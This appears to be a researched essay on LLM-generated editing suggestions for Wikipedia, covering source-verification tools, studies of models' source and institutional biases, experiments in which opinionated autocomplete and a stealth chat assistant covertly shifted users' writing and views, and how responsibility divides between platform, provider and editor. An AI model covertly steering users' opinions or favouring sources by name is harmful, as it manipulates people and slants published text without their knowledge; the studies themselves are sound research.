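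In December 2025, people made 78,460 edits to English Wikipedia that added a citation through VisualEditor. A tool that could evaluate half of them would check about 40,000 edits a month, or nearly one a minute. If each edit added one citation and 10% of those citations were unsupported, the rates above imply about 8,200 flags a month, of which 5,400 would be wrong.

Isaac and product staff wanted to know by the end of March 2026 whether the results were suitable for newcomers or mainly useful to patrollers. They also listed newer models to test, from ones with about four billion parameters to a Qwen model with 397 billion, but posted no results for them on the task.

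Wikimedia Phabricator's *Deploy Source Verification as an experimental suggestion* would limit the feature to English Wikipedia editors with at least 250 edits, so newcomers wouldn't see it. In July its deployment plan was still marked "TODO", and staff hadn't decided which link to check when a citation has several. A commenter recommended almost always using the archived copy, because links go dead. The exception is when the publisher has since corrected the page, because the archived copy would support a claim the publisher has withdrawn.

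In August, engineers built a version for the editing screen that displayed mock results, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Build PoC for integrating LLM-generated Source Verification suggestions into Suggestion Mode*. It would connect to the real service once that existed, so source suggestions were some way behind style suggestions in development. There is therefore no public evidence yet of how editors respond to source suggestions at scale, and Alaexis's tool had only 14 active users in the spring.

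### Do models rate news outlets as experts do?

A model could also advise editors on whether a source is reliable. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) had three generic models classify 2,302 English-language news sites as reliable or unreliable. They gave the models the text of each homepage but no definition of "reliable", so the study tested the models' default judgements.

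The models agreed with NewsGuard, a company whose staff rate news sites, on 85 to 97% of the sites it rated unreliable. They did worse on the reliable sites, and GPT-4o mini classed a third of those as unreliable. The models matched over 90% of the high and low ratings from a second service, Media Bias/Fact Check, but diverged on sites of medium credibility. GPT-4o mini called 75% of these unreliable and Llama 3.1 called 66% unreliable, while Gemini 1.5 Flash split them almost evenly.

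The choice of model therefore matters most for middling sources, which are also the ones editors are likely to argue about. Among sites that NewsGuard rated as reliable, all three models also misclassified right-leaning ones as unreliable substantially more often than centrist or left-leaning ones.

These models are old, and a homepage doesn't show how a newspaper handles corrections, which is part of what NewsGuard assesses. NewsGuard's ratings are also judgements that reasonable people dispute. A current model probably knows more about individual outlets, but that doesn't settle whether a mediocre one is good enough.

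However, asking a model to rate sources may not reveal how it treats them in practice. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models from six providers by showing them pairs of equivalent news stories attributed to different outlets. The researchers counted a model as preferring an outlet if it consistently picked the story with that outlet's name on it. The resulting rankings often differed from those the models gave when asked directly. A platform that audits a model by asking which newspapers it trusts could get a misleading answer.

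In a second experiment, the researchers used real coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, a site that presents left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles side by side. Each model had to choose one of the three articles. Showing the outlets' names substantially changed the choices, and when the researchers swapped the names between articles, the models tended to choose the same outlet name rather than the same article. Right-leaning articles were chosen more often when they carried a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name. Telling the models not to favour any outlet had little effect on the preference and sometimes strengthened it.

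Larger models generally had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences tended to favour the same sources. Post-training also mattered, as two models built on the same Llama base but trained differently afterwards had markedly different preferences. A platform that picks an off-the-shelf model therefore also gets a ranking of publishers that nobody at the platform has seen.

A preference for certain sources isn't necessarily a fault. Khan and colleagues take no position on whether these preferences are desirable, and Wikipedia's own guideline tells editors to consider a publisher's reputation. The models' preferences also suited the subject to some extent. They chose papers attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health, but only 19% of the time for computer vision.

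Suggestions can go wrong when a source's name influences a model more than the content does. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 models that choose products, hotels and research papers for a user. The model picked the worse of two items about two thirds of the time when it preferred that item's source to the better item's. It almost never made the opposite mistake. Hiding the source weakened the effect, as did giving the model missing information or a prompt that countered its preconceptions about the source. Specific corrections may therefore work better than the general instruction that failed with the news articles, though the two studies differ too much for a direct comparison.

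Models also tend to favour institutions. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), researchers gave 13 models conflicting information from different kinds of source. Eleven preferred both governments and newspapers to both social media users and named individuals. This is often sensible, but a source that is reliable in general can be unsuitable for a particular claim. An article about a government's treatment of prisoners, for example, shouldn't rely on the government's account just because it comes from an institution.

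### Wikipedia's own list of sources

English Wikipedia's volunteers keep a list of sources that they have repeatedly discussed, known as the perennial sources list. In March 2023 it covered these numbers of web domains, according to *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia* (2024):

| Volunteers' verdict | Domains |
|---|---|
| Generally reliable | 184 |
| No consensus | 137 |
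| Generally unreliable | 178 |
| Deprecated | 125 |
| Blacklisted | 569 |

A test that asks a model for "reliable" or "unreliable" leaves no room for the "no consensus" verdict. The researchers who gathered these figures left out the 137 domains with that verdict because they wanted to train a two-way classifier. That is reasonable for training, but an editor may well want advice about these sources, and the honest advice is that experienced editors disagree.

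The list is also incomplete on purpose. As *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* (2023) explains, volunteers classify only sources that have come up for discussion repeatedly, so a good local newspaper that nobody has challenged won't be on it. A tool that treated every unlisted source as doubtful would misapply the list, much as a tool that flags every "landmark" misapplies the list of puffery words.

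Whether a source is acceptable can depend on the claim it supports, even if the source has been deprecated. Volunteer editors have deprecated the business database Crunchbase, for example, and they generally prohibit the use of deprecated sources. But these sources still come up in discussions of what subjects have written about themselves, although editors prefer reliable secondary sources there too. An automatic warning on every link to a deprecated source would often be right, but it couldn't settle those discussions.

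Most other language editions of Wikipedia offer less guidance on sources. *A Comparative Study of Reference Reliability in Multiple Language Editions of Wikipedia* (2023) found that only 12 editions had a list of sources in May 2023, and that volunteers were actively maintaining six of them. The Persian list had 14 sources, and the French one gave no explicit reliability labels. Where an edition has no list, editors would have no local judgement to weigh against a model's default rating.

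A generic model can rate any outlet in seconds, whereas the volunteers' list covers only a small fraction of outlets. But editors can read the discussions behind the list and reopen them. The Wikimedia Foundation seems to recognise this in its plans for a separate feature that comments on a reference's reliability. Where a project has reached a consensus on a source, experienced volunteers would define the message that people see when they try to cite it. It seems sensible to leave reliability to the community and use the model only to check whether a source supports a claim, since readers can test that verdict by opening the source.

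### Sources in news stories

In a newsroom, a "source" is often a person, and an editor checking a story wants to know who said what and why the reporter quoted them. Vincent, Shi and Fang (2026), in *LLM Performance Benchmark for Journalistic Source Annotations*, tested 13 off-the-shelf models on this at Santa Clara University. Trained students had marked 645 sourced statements in 43 published articles, recording each source's type, name and title, and any text that explained why the reporter had included the source. The models received the same detailed instructions, which had taken 50 rounds of revision.

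The models were good at identifying types, names and titles, mostly scoring between 80% and 93%. They were worse at finding the statements. The researchers suggest 80% as a rough minimum for practical use. Only three models reached it, though the summary names just two. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 84%. GPT-5 scored 74%, below the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. However, the researchers had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which may have lowered some of the scores.

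The models did worst at finding the reason for including a source. Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest, at 56%, and most models scored below 50%. They did better when the explanation, such as a clause about what an organisation studies, was next to the statement. They often missed it when it was several paragraphs away or consisted of somebody's experience instead of a job title. In an article about voting rights for people with felony convictions, three models also missed a statement that began with "Several of them said", where "them" referred to people the police had arrested for voting.

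Newer models would probably score higher, and the benchmark doesn't test whether a source is trustworthy. But the pattern matters for a tool that warns editors about weak sourcing. In a story about people who had lost their vote, such a tool would easily recognise a police chief's title, but it might not find the paragraph that explains why a man who had lost his vote was worth quoting. It could then flag him as the weaker source.

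## Does human review leave the judgement with people?

A person can refuse every suggestion described so far. Newspaper editors take advice from lawyers, subeditors and spouses, and people still regard the decisions as the editors' own. A Wikipedia editor interviewed by Zhou and colleagues said that, whatever tools you use, "you are still the last one to make the decision". On this view, a model's defaults shape only the advice, and the judgement belongs to the person who accepts or rejects it.

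Human review is a good defence if the reviewer can tell good advice from bad. The reviewer needs enough knowledge of the rule to notice when a card misapplies it, time to think, access to any source the card is about, and freedom to reject the advice.

Freedom to decline a suggestion is probably the easiest to provide. In the Wikimedia Foundation's *Conduct usability study of Suggestion Mode MVP (newcomers)*, newcomers who tried a mock-up understood that they could skip or hide suggestions. Access to sources is harder to provide, because an editor who can't get a book or a paywalled paper has to trust the suggestion or ignore it. The same newcomers cared most about suggestions on citations and verification, which they would find hardest to check, and found writing-style suggestions less meaningful.

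### Experienced editors and newcomers

The experienced editors in the interviews had ways of checking a model's output. One checked every word, searched the web for unfamiliar terms and asked friends. Another put the same question to several chatbots and compared the answers. This check is weaker than it seems, because different companies' models make many of the same mistakes.

Newcomers often used the model to learn the rules. One compared it to a "school" and had asked it how to start an article. The model correctly answered that articles need citations and a notable subject. But someone who learns the rules from a model can't use them to catch the model's mistakes about the rules. A suggestion card puts a newcomer in a similar position, because it both states the rule and applies it.

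Zhou and colleagues argue that newcomers used to start with small fixes and learn from other editors' reactions. With a model, they can attempt harder work immediately, but they have to judge its output before they have learned how. Many of Suggestion Mode's tasks are small, so it could partly restore the old way of learning if its suggestions are right.

Human review does not always leave the judgement with people. A commenter on the Wikimedia Foundation's *Introduce a way to offer feedback about Edit Suggestions* had just seen a suggestion to add a reference to an article's opening section. The commenter assumed that this went against an English Wikipedia convention, and first thought of fixing the suggestion instead of the article. A newcomer would more likely have looked for a reference.

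Staff expected to offer the reporting form only to experienced editors at first. Another commenter, Sdkb, had warned that when Wikipedia makes it very easy for newcomers to post a message, many write gibberish or ask for homework help. The restriction is sensible, but newcomers could then only decline or ignore a bad suggestion.

### Autocomplete with an opinion

The best-known experiment on whether AI suggestions influence writers is Jakesch and colleagues' *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). The researchers asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for one side and did not tell the participants.

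Independent judges then labelled the sentences. Compared with the control group, who wrote alone, people who wrote with the favourable model were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good, and people who wrote with the critical model were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable model said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group.

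The effect size, d, was about 0.5 for the text and about 0.2 for the writers' own opinions. It is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary). If the answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 puts the average person in the treated group ahead of 69% of the control group, and 0.2 puts them ahead of 58%.

Haste explains part of this. People who finished in under 160 seconds moved furthest towards the model's side, by 0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1, but those who took four to six minutes still moved by 0.20. Only 10% of people who agreed with the model, and 30% of those who disagreed, thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

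Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this with two experiments on 2,582 people, published in March 2026 and described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026). In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing, some with suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured it. The opinions of those given suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the suggested position, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote alone. A plain list of the same arguments had a weaker effect.

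The second experiment used GPT-4 and four other topics, including the death penalty and fracking. The researchers had recorded the 1,097 participants' opinions weeks earlier, so they could compare each person's views before and after. The opinions of those who had AI help again moved towards the model's side, while the control group's did not. Telling people about the bias, whether beforehand or afterwards, made no difference. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three quarters of those given suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced".

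Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of participants in the first experiment who accepted none of the suggested text. This suggests that AI suggestions can influence people who refuse them. However, these participants were self-selected, so the finding is less secure than the comparison between randomly assigned groups.

### Why do writers feel in control?

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied what happens while people write. They had 19 people write with an opinionated model, then replayed each session and asked what the person had been thinking. They also analysed 1,291 of the sessions from the 2023 experiment.

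The writers felt in charge because they could reject or change anything. But many had stopped asking themselves what they thought and were asking whether they agreed with the suggestion. One, who had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, accepted a series of criticisms of it because "no matter how negative the suggestions were, they weren't wrong". Another read the suggestions in full for the first four sentences, then began accepting them without reading to the end.

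The first of these writers shows how an article could lose its balance even if someone reviewed every change. Wikipedia's neutrality policy covers proportion as well as accuracy, so a series of true sentences can violate it. Reviewers find no error in each suggestion, but nobody asks what else the model could have suggested. As Bhat and colleagues put it, writers could accept or reject an idea but "could not choose which AI ideas they saw."

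In the session data, people who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had 3.97 times the odds of writing about it. That would raise a 20% chance of mentioning loneliness, for example, to about 50%. Counting only the words people typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. Part of this link probably runs the other way, since a model continues what the writer has started, so someone already writing about loneliness will get suggestions about it. But people were randomly assigned a favourable or critical model, and the two groups also wrote about different topics.

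The effect is probably weaker for Wikipedia's cards than in these experiments. Autocomplete appears at the cursor while the writer is still forming a thought, whereas a card appears beside a finished paragraph, so the editor can compare the two. Bhat and colleagues recommend this kind of placement for suggestions that might change a text's topic or stance. Longer suggestions may also have more influence, according to earlier research cited in *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of single-word suggestions. A flag on one word should therefore leave more to the editor than a replacement paragraph does.

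People can also change their minds after seeing an AI's answer, even when they have already formed their own view. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw the answer of an AI that the researchers had made biased. Participants changed their answer in about 33% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them, and almost never when it agreed.

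### When nobody tells the model to take a side

No sensible platform would secretly instruct its model to argue about fracking. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha's *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) is a closer test of an off-the-shelf model, because its prompt did not mention culture. The researchers asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write about a favourite food, a festival or holiday and a public figure, and to draft an email requesting leave. Just over half of the participants got short autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o.

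The researchers tried adding "Give American suggestions" to the prompt but left it out after finding that the model gave Western suggestions either way, unless the writer had already supplied some Indian context. Its suggestions included pizza and sushi for food and Christmas for festivals. When Indian participants wrote about a public figure, the first name the model suggested was never the one they chose.

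The average similarity between Indian and American essays, on a scale where 1 means the same, rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them (d = 0.44). Indian writing moved towards the Americans' unassisted style (d = 0.22) more than American writing moved towards the Indians' (d = 0.12). This happened even though Indian participants altered or deleted at least one accepted suggestion in 63.5% of their tasks.

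The study is small, and its significance tests look stronger than they are because the similarity scores aren't independent. The researchers compared every Indian essay with every American one on the same topic, which turned 53 people's unassisted essays into 2,784 scores. A separate test supports the same conclusion, though. A simple classifier correctly identified the writer's country 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% with them. For the emails, which had no festivals or film stars to reveal the writer's country, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%.

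An Indian participant who wrote about Diwali without AI suggestions mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who had AI suggestions, wrote about family gatherings, gifts and "happiness and warmth". Nothing in the second essay is false, and a reviewer who saw only that essay would have no reason to object.

Mor Naaman, of Cornell Tech, co-wrote this study and all three on opinionated autocomplete. Bhat and colleagues also reused the 2023 data. The findings fit together well, but they would be more convincing if independent groups replicated them, preferably on somebody else's text and with current models.

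### Studies that found less

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment with a chat assistant that covertly argued for or against a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone). The assistant changed views very little, and people with strong views were affected about as much as people near the middle.

Eight weeks of ordinary use is a more realistic test than one essay. But the assistant brought up basic income in only 11% of the conversations where it could have, so participants may have seen too little persuasion to be affected by it. In contrast, when people write an essay about the death penalty with autocomplete, every suggestion is about that topic.

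Suggestions could change articles even if they never changed an editor's opinions. In the 2023 experiment, they had a much larger effect on the text than on the writers' opinions, and Wikipedia's readers see only the text.

The evidence on warnings is mixed as well. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports the effect its title describes, the opposite of what Williams-Ceci and colleagues found. Its participants classified tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common, first with an AI's help and then alone. That task has a right answer that anyone can see by looking again, unlike questions about the death penalty. A warning that suggestions may be wrong could therefore help editors catch a misread date but do much less about slanted wording.

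### What the Foundation measures

The Wikimedia Foundation tested Suggestion Mode on newcomers before it had any model-written style suggestions to show them. According to the foundation's *Start Suggestion Mode experiment in TestKitchen*, participants were logged-in users with 100 edits or fewer, on fifteen Wikipedias. Half of them, chosen at random, got suggestions.

For the Wikimedia Foundation's *[Suggestion Mode] Report on leading indicators*, staff counted how many newcomers accepted suggestions, declined them, abandoned their edits, or published "constructive" edits. They also planned to check how often volunteers undid the resulting edits or blocked the people who made them. *Reference Check AB Test Analysis*, on an earlier Foundation feature, defines a constructive edit as one that nobody reverts within 48 hours.

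By June 25, 2026, suggestions were available in 54.7% of editing sessions, but newcomers had looked at one in only 14.7%. Of those who did, 29.2% accepted at least one and 25.9% declined at least one, so at least 44.9% did neither. Staff noted that people decline Edit Checks more often, about 55% of the time. That comparison makes suggestions look better received than they are, because editors must answer a check but can ignore a suggestion.

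The people who looked at a suggestion did far better than the control group:

| Measure | Control group | Newcomers who saw a suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Made a constructive edit on their first day | 27.1% | 56.9% |
| Published the edit they had started | 45.5% | 65.0% |
| Published edit was constructive | 78.9% | 84.0% |
| Left without changing anything | 21.0% | 16.0% |
| Made changes, then left without publishing | 7.0% | 8.4% |

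Staff called the results promising but warned that people who click on a suggestion are keener to begin with. They said they could not draw meaningful conclusions about whether Suggestion Mode works, and planned another experiment in which more newcomers would see a suggestion.

The overall result supports their caution. If seeing a suggestion had raised the first figure from 27.1% to 56.9%, a gain of 29.8 percentage points, for 14.7% of the treatment group, the whole group would have gained about 0.147 × 29.8 = 4.4 points, a relative increase of 16%. Staff measured a relative increase of 2%, with a 90% probability that the treatment group had done better. The calculation is rough because it treats sessions as people, but it suggests that most of the gap in the table is due to who chose to look at suggestions.

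None of these measures can distinguish good judgement from "accept, accept, accept". For that, staff would need to know whether newcomers accept good suggestions more often than bad ones. If b is the share of suggestions that are bad, and people accept a share B of the bad ones and G of the good ones, then the share of accepted suggestions that are bad is

b × B / (b × B + (1 − b) × G).

Suppose 20% of suggestions are bad. If newcomers accept 30% of the good and the bad alike, 20% of what they accept is bad, so their review hasn't lowered the share of bad suggestions. If they accept 60% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, only 4% of what they accept is bad. The overall acceptance rate could look reasonable in either case. The Foundation could estimate the acceptance rates for good and bad suggestions separately by having experienced editors sort a batch of suggestions into good and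 bad, then showing the batch to newcomers in a practice copy of an article.

The planned test of model-written suggestions has a similar main measure to the first experiment. The Wikimedia Foundation's *[MILESTONE] Launch controlled experiment of LLM-generated MoS Suggestions* describes a test of whether the suggestions make newcomers more likely to publish constructive edits on mobile, and records no result.

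### Could anyone see a slow shift?

In the January 2026 test output, a small model deleted a French town's Breton and Gallo names as redundant. If a newcomer accepted that suggestion and nobody undid it within two days, the Foundation would count it as an accepted suggestion, a completed edit and a constructive edit. If this happened in 500 articles, all of these measures would improve even though Wikipedia had lost many regional names.

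Patrollers would struggle to notice a tilt, because they see one edit at a time. Suppose 1,000 accepted suggestions each remove or add a local detail, and 600 remove one. A patroller who looked at ten of them would expect about six removals instead of five, which wouldn't seem unusual. If removals and additions were equally likely, the number of removals in all 1,000 would rarely differ from 500 by more than about 30, so anyone who counted them all would see the tilt.

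So the shift is detectable, but only by someone who looks at many edits together and has some idea of what to count. Staff could avoid deciding in advance what to count by training a classifier, like Agarwal and colleagues', to tell accepted suggestions from edits by newcomers in the control group. They could then examine which words distinguish the suggestions.

The Foundation has some of what it would need. It had a control group, and in the Wikimedia Foundation's *[Suggestion Mode] Announce proposed start of controlled experiment* it promised volunteers instructions for identifying edits made with the feature. Refusals may be harder to study. The task on feedback left open what it would take to link a declined suggestion to the exact passage it concerned. Without that link, staff can count refusals but can't easily see what people refused. A drift in style might also take years to matter,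 while the Foundation chose wikis for the first experiment partly so that it could reach a statistically significant result within six weeks.

### Community Notes on X

On the social network X, users write and rate Community Notes, which are short corrections or pieces of context for other people's posts. In July 2025, X announced a pilot in which outside developers' AI programs could also draft notes, with a label marking them as AI-written. People still rate every note, and X shows one only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

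X publishes the method. In its basic form, the system predicts the rating that person u will give note n as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Here μ is the average rating, i_u is how generous the rater is, and i_n is how helpful the note seems to raters of all kinds. The factors f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a spectrum of viewpoints, which the system infers from past ratings. If only raters on one side like a note, the last term accounts for its good ratings and i_n stays low. X shows a note when i_n passes a threshold.

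Keeping a draft hidden until a varied group of raters approves it leaves people with more of the decision than a suggestion card does, because one hasty click can't publish the draft. On Wikipedia, one editor can change the article by accepting a suggestion, and other volunteers can object only afterwards.

However, raters can choose only among existing drafts. Users had some say at launch, because AI programs could write notes only for posts where users had requested one, but the programs and their developers still determined which requests to take up. If neither a program nor a person drafts a note for a misleading post, raters have nothing to rate. The writer of a draft also picks its facts and sources. A rater who thinks a note is accurate but beside the point can vote it down, but would have to write a better one to replace it.

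Programs can draft notes much faster than people can rate them, so human-written notes may have to compete for raters' attention. Developers can also tune their programs on past ratings, which rewards drafts that raters like. Raters usually like accurate notes, but people also like text that merely sounds neutral, as when readers preferred GPT-4's rewrites to those of Wikipedia's editors.

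## How should responsibility be divided between platform and model provider?

Suppose a newcomer accepts a suggestion to delete a French town's Breton name, and residents complain. Everyone involved has an excuse, though some excuses are better than others. The newcomer trusted Wikipedia, the Wikimedia Foundation never asked for that deletion, the company that trained the model probably knew nothing about the town, and the volunteers who wrote the style rules didn't build the tool.

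Responsibility here means being rightly answerable for an outcome. Whoever is responsible owes the people affected an explanation, and usually some effort to repair the damage and prevent a repeat. Liability is separate, because the law can make an organisation pay for harm it could not have prevented.

Philosophers disagree about the details, but most would excuse someone who had no influence over an outcome or no way of knowing about it. Three questions cover most of what matters here:

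- **Control:** Could this person or organisation have changed the outcome?
- **Knowledge:** Did they know what was likely to happen, or could they have found out with reasonable effort?
- **A reasonable alternative:** Could they have done something better at an acceptable cost?

Responsibility isn't a fixed amount that shrinks as more people share it. If two people push a parked car into a river, each of them may be fully answerable for the car. So a platform doesn't become less responsible just because the provider is responsible too, and it helps to ask who controlled each stage of a suggestion:

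| Stage | Who has most control | What they can know | What they could do instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model | Provider | What it rewarded in training and what its tests found, but little about any one site's rules | Train differently, or publish the tendencies it knows about |
| Writing the content rules | Community | How editors apply the rules, but not how a model will | Clarify a rule, or oppose its use in the tool |
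| Choosing the model and writing the prompt | Platform | Its own instructions and test results, but little about the training | Test more, pick another model, or build no tool |
| Deciding what to show, and to whom | Platform | How often suggestions are wrong, if it measures this | Limit the tool to experienced editors, or hold back doubtful suggestions |
| Accepting a suggestion | Editor | The text and perhaps the source, though a newcomer may not know the rule | Decline, skip or ask someone |
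| Updating the model | Provider for a rented model, platform for one it runs itself | Roughly what changed | Keep the old version available, or give notice |
| Catching mistakes afterwards | Platform and community | Staff can see totals, while patrollers see single edits | Undo edits, or switch the feature off |

### Does the platform answer for everything?

There is a good case that the platform is responsible for the suggestions. It chose to use a language model, picked which one, wrote the prompt, and decided which text to send and who would see the result. It is also the only party that can easily compare the model's output with the site's own rules. The platform can complain to the model provider about bad output, but it should still answer to its users for showing it to them.

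The providers' own documents support this view. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks OpenAI's fixed rules first, then system messages, which only OpenAI can write, then developers' instructions, then users' instructions. A platform that rents an OpenAI model is a developer, and OpenAI gives developers a lot of freedom. In one example in the spec, a developer instructs the model to argue against affirmative action. The model should comply, although the user may not know about the instruction.

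Anthropic takes a similar position on operators, its term for businesses that build on its models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models, tells the model to respect an operator's right to make reasonable product decisions without justifying them. A platform that accepts this freedom can hardly blame the provider for the decisions it makes with it.

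A good reason to build an AI tool doesn't settle who is responsible for the tool's mistakes. A platform might argue that editors already paste text from ChatGPT into articles, so its tool replaces something worse. That may well be a good reason to build it.

The platform has a better excuse where it couldn't have known about a problem. It can test only for faults that somebody has thought of, and if it rents its model, it doesn't know everything the model receives. OpenAI may add system messages to a developer's input, and acknowledges that developers may be unaware of them. A platform that rents can also lose some ways to inspect the model. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), developers who use GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can't adjust its temperature (how much randomness goes into its word choices) or see the probabilities it assigns to words. Without these probabilities, a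 platform that wanted to set its own threshold for flags would have to prompt the model for a confidence rating, or run each passage several times and count how often the model flagged it.

### What does the provider answer for?

The provider chose the defaults, and at least one provider, OpenAI, openly describes them as choices. In its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a default is the model's "best guess" at what to do when nobody has specified a preference. OpenAI adds that intelligence alone can't determine which trade-offs a model should make about ethics and values. A provider that believes this can't describe its defaults as a neutral by-product of making the model more intelligent.

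OpenAI's default on contested topics closely resembles Wikipedia's neutrality policy. The model should describe significant views fairly, especially those that reliable sources support, and give each attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. It should avoid subjective terms unless quoting or citing a specific source.

However, OpenAI wants the model to present the strongest arguments for each position, while Wikipedia's editors report the arguments that published sources make. The two also treat moral questions differently. OpenAI's default is for the model to take no side on euthanasia, for example, but to state clearly that genocide is wrong. Wikipedia's neutrality policy has long used genocide to illustrate the opposite practice, in which an article can report that a particular person called genocide evil but shouldn't say so in Wikipedia's own voice. Both rules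 are sensible for their purposes, since a chatbot answers somebody's question and an encyclopedia summarises sources. But a model that followed the chatbot rule in an encyclopedia article would be applying the wrong policy.

The platform could correct this in its prompt. OpenAI lets the model drop its defaults on tone and style when the context suggests it, but says that only an explicit instruction should change its defaults on truthfulness and objectivity. A prompt that only mentions Wikipedia might therefore not be enough. Somebody at the platform would also first have to notice the difference.

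Publishing these defaults moves some responsibility to the platform, which could have read them, but only if the model behaves as described. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't fully match the document, partly because training lags behind revisions and can accidentally teach something else. Askell and colleagues admit much the same, and promise that Anthropic will report known departures in its system cards, the documents it publishes about its models. They also generally prefer cultivating good judgement in the model to giving it strict rules, and accept that this makes its behaviour less predictable. The suggestions may be better as a result, but a platform will find it harder to predict how the model will settle an open case.

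The documents are also incomplete and keep changing. OpenAI's published Model Spec leaves out some internal policy distinctions. According to *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic may give Claude supplementary guidelines on subjects such as medical advice, and Claude should generally put these ahead of ordinary helpfulness. OpenAI last revised the Model Spec on August 18, 2026. The summary in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mentions teenagers, false premises and the model's account of its own limits, but no change to the default on objectivity. A platform that relied on the previous year's version would probably still be right about neutrality, but it would need to check.

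*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) finds that providers still disclaim legal accountability for what happens when people use their services. The paper starts from Helen Nissenbaum's observation in the 1990s that software companies demanded property rights in their programs while denying, as far as they could, any accountability for what the programs did. A company that sold a program on a disk at least lost control of that copy, whereas a company that rents out a model can change it, withdraw it or rewrite the terms of use. Small customers usually get a standard take-it-or-leave-it contract.

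Usage policies mostly protect the model provider. OpenAI, for example, can act against the account of a developer who uses a model for certain kinds of intentional deception. That is reasonable, but a platform has no comparable power over a provider whose model turns out to be slanted. The platform can complain or leave, and leaving is difficult if it has built its software around the model.

Contract terms can settle who pays, and may give a platform fair warning about what it has agreed to check, but they can't settle who is morally responsible. An editor who sees a bad suggestion never agreed to those terms, and if the provider knew about a fault, a customer's acceptance of the terms doesn't change that.

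Providers do have one very good defence, which is that they can't foresee how a local rule applies to a local case. Nobody could have expected OpenAI to know that editors of wrestling articles accept "gimmick". Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what each participant can see. An organisation generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps one step further. The provider therefore can't see the article, the talk page or the editor, just as the platform can't see the training.

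However, a provider can ask customers how they plan to use the model, and a platform can learn a lot about a model by testing it, even without seeing the training data. Ignorance is a good excuse only when finding out would have been unreasonably hard. The provider should therefore answer for the model's general tendencies, for accurately describing the ones it knows about, and for giving notice when they change. It shouldn't have to answer for every misapplied style rule on every site.

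Cobbe and colleagues don't offer a method for dividing responsibility. They think that usually nobody controls the whole chain, but that a single organisation may still sometimes be the right one to hold to account. Readers can easily take this argument too far. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, summarises it as showing that there is often no single entity one can legitimately hold accountable. For most faults in a suggestion tool with one platform, one prompt and one model, a single organisation is probably the right one to hold to account.

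### Downloaded models and rented ones

When a provider releases a model's weights, it gives up most of its control over the model. Alibaba doesn't see what the Wikimedia Foundation does with its copy of Qwen. If Alibaba discovered a fault, it could publish a warning or a corrected version, but only the Foundation could install the corrected version. So once a warning is out, the Foundation is responsible for keeping a faulty model in use. Alibaba remains responsible for how it trained the model and what it told people about it, because it did both before releasing the weights.

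Neumann and Singh warn that open weights don't make a whole system transparent, because other companies' software around the model may still be closed. This is a serious problem for a platform that buys a finished product built on an open model, but less so for the Foundation, which builds much of the surrounding software itself. The Foundation can find out what its tool does much more easily than most platforms can, so it has fewer excuses than they do.

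The provider of a rented model controls its updates. OpenAI offers developers a model name, "chat-latest", that points to whichever model currently serves ChatGPT. Between late June and late November 2026, OpenAI switched the name to a new version four times. Each time, OpenAI recommended other models for live products and warned that it would keep updating "chat-latest". A platform that used the name anyway would have been choosing to let its editorial defaults change with OpenAI's updates.

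A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. On September 25, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made both models worse at understanding images. It announced the fix, kept the same names, and advised developers who used images to rerun their tests. The fix shouldn't have affected a tool that only reads text, but the platform has to rely on the provider to tell it about such changes.

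### The person who clicked "accept"

The argument for holding the editor responsible has a long tradition on Wikipedia. The edit carries the editor's name, and the editor was free to reject the suggestion and was the last person who could have stopped it. If accepting a suggestion were an excuse, people could publish anything without being responsible for it, as long as a model had proposed it.

This seems right for an experienced editor with access to the source, who has control, can check whether the suggestion is correct, and can always decline it. A newcomer has the same button but knows much less, and the platform has good reason to know that people tend to defer to suggestions.

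The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest person takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the machine and the company behind it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979. Many accounts stressed the operators' errors, although a misleading light in the control room had indicated that an open valve was closed.

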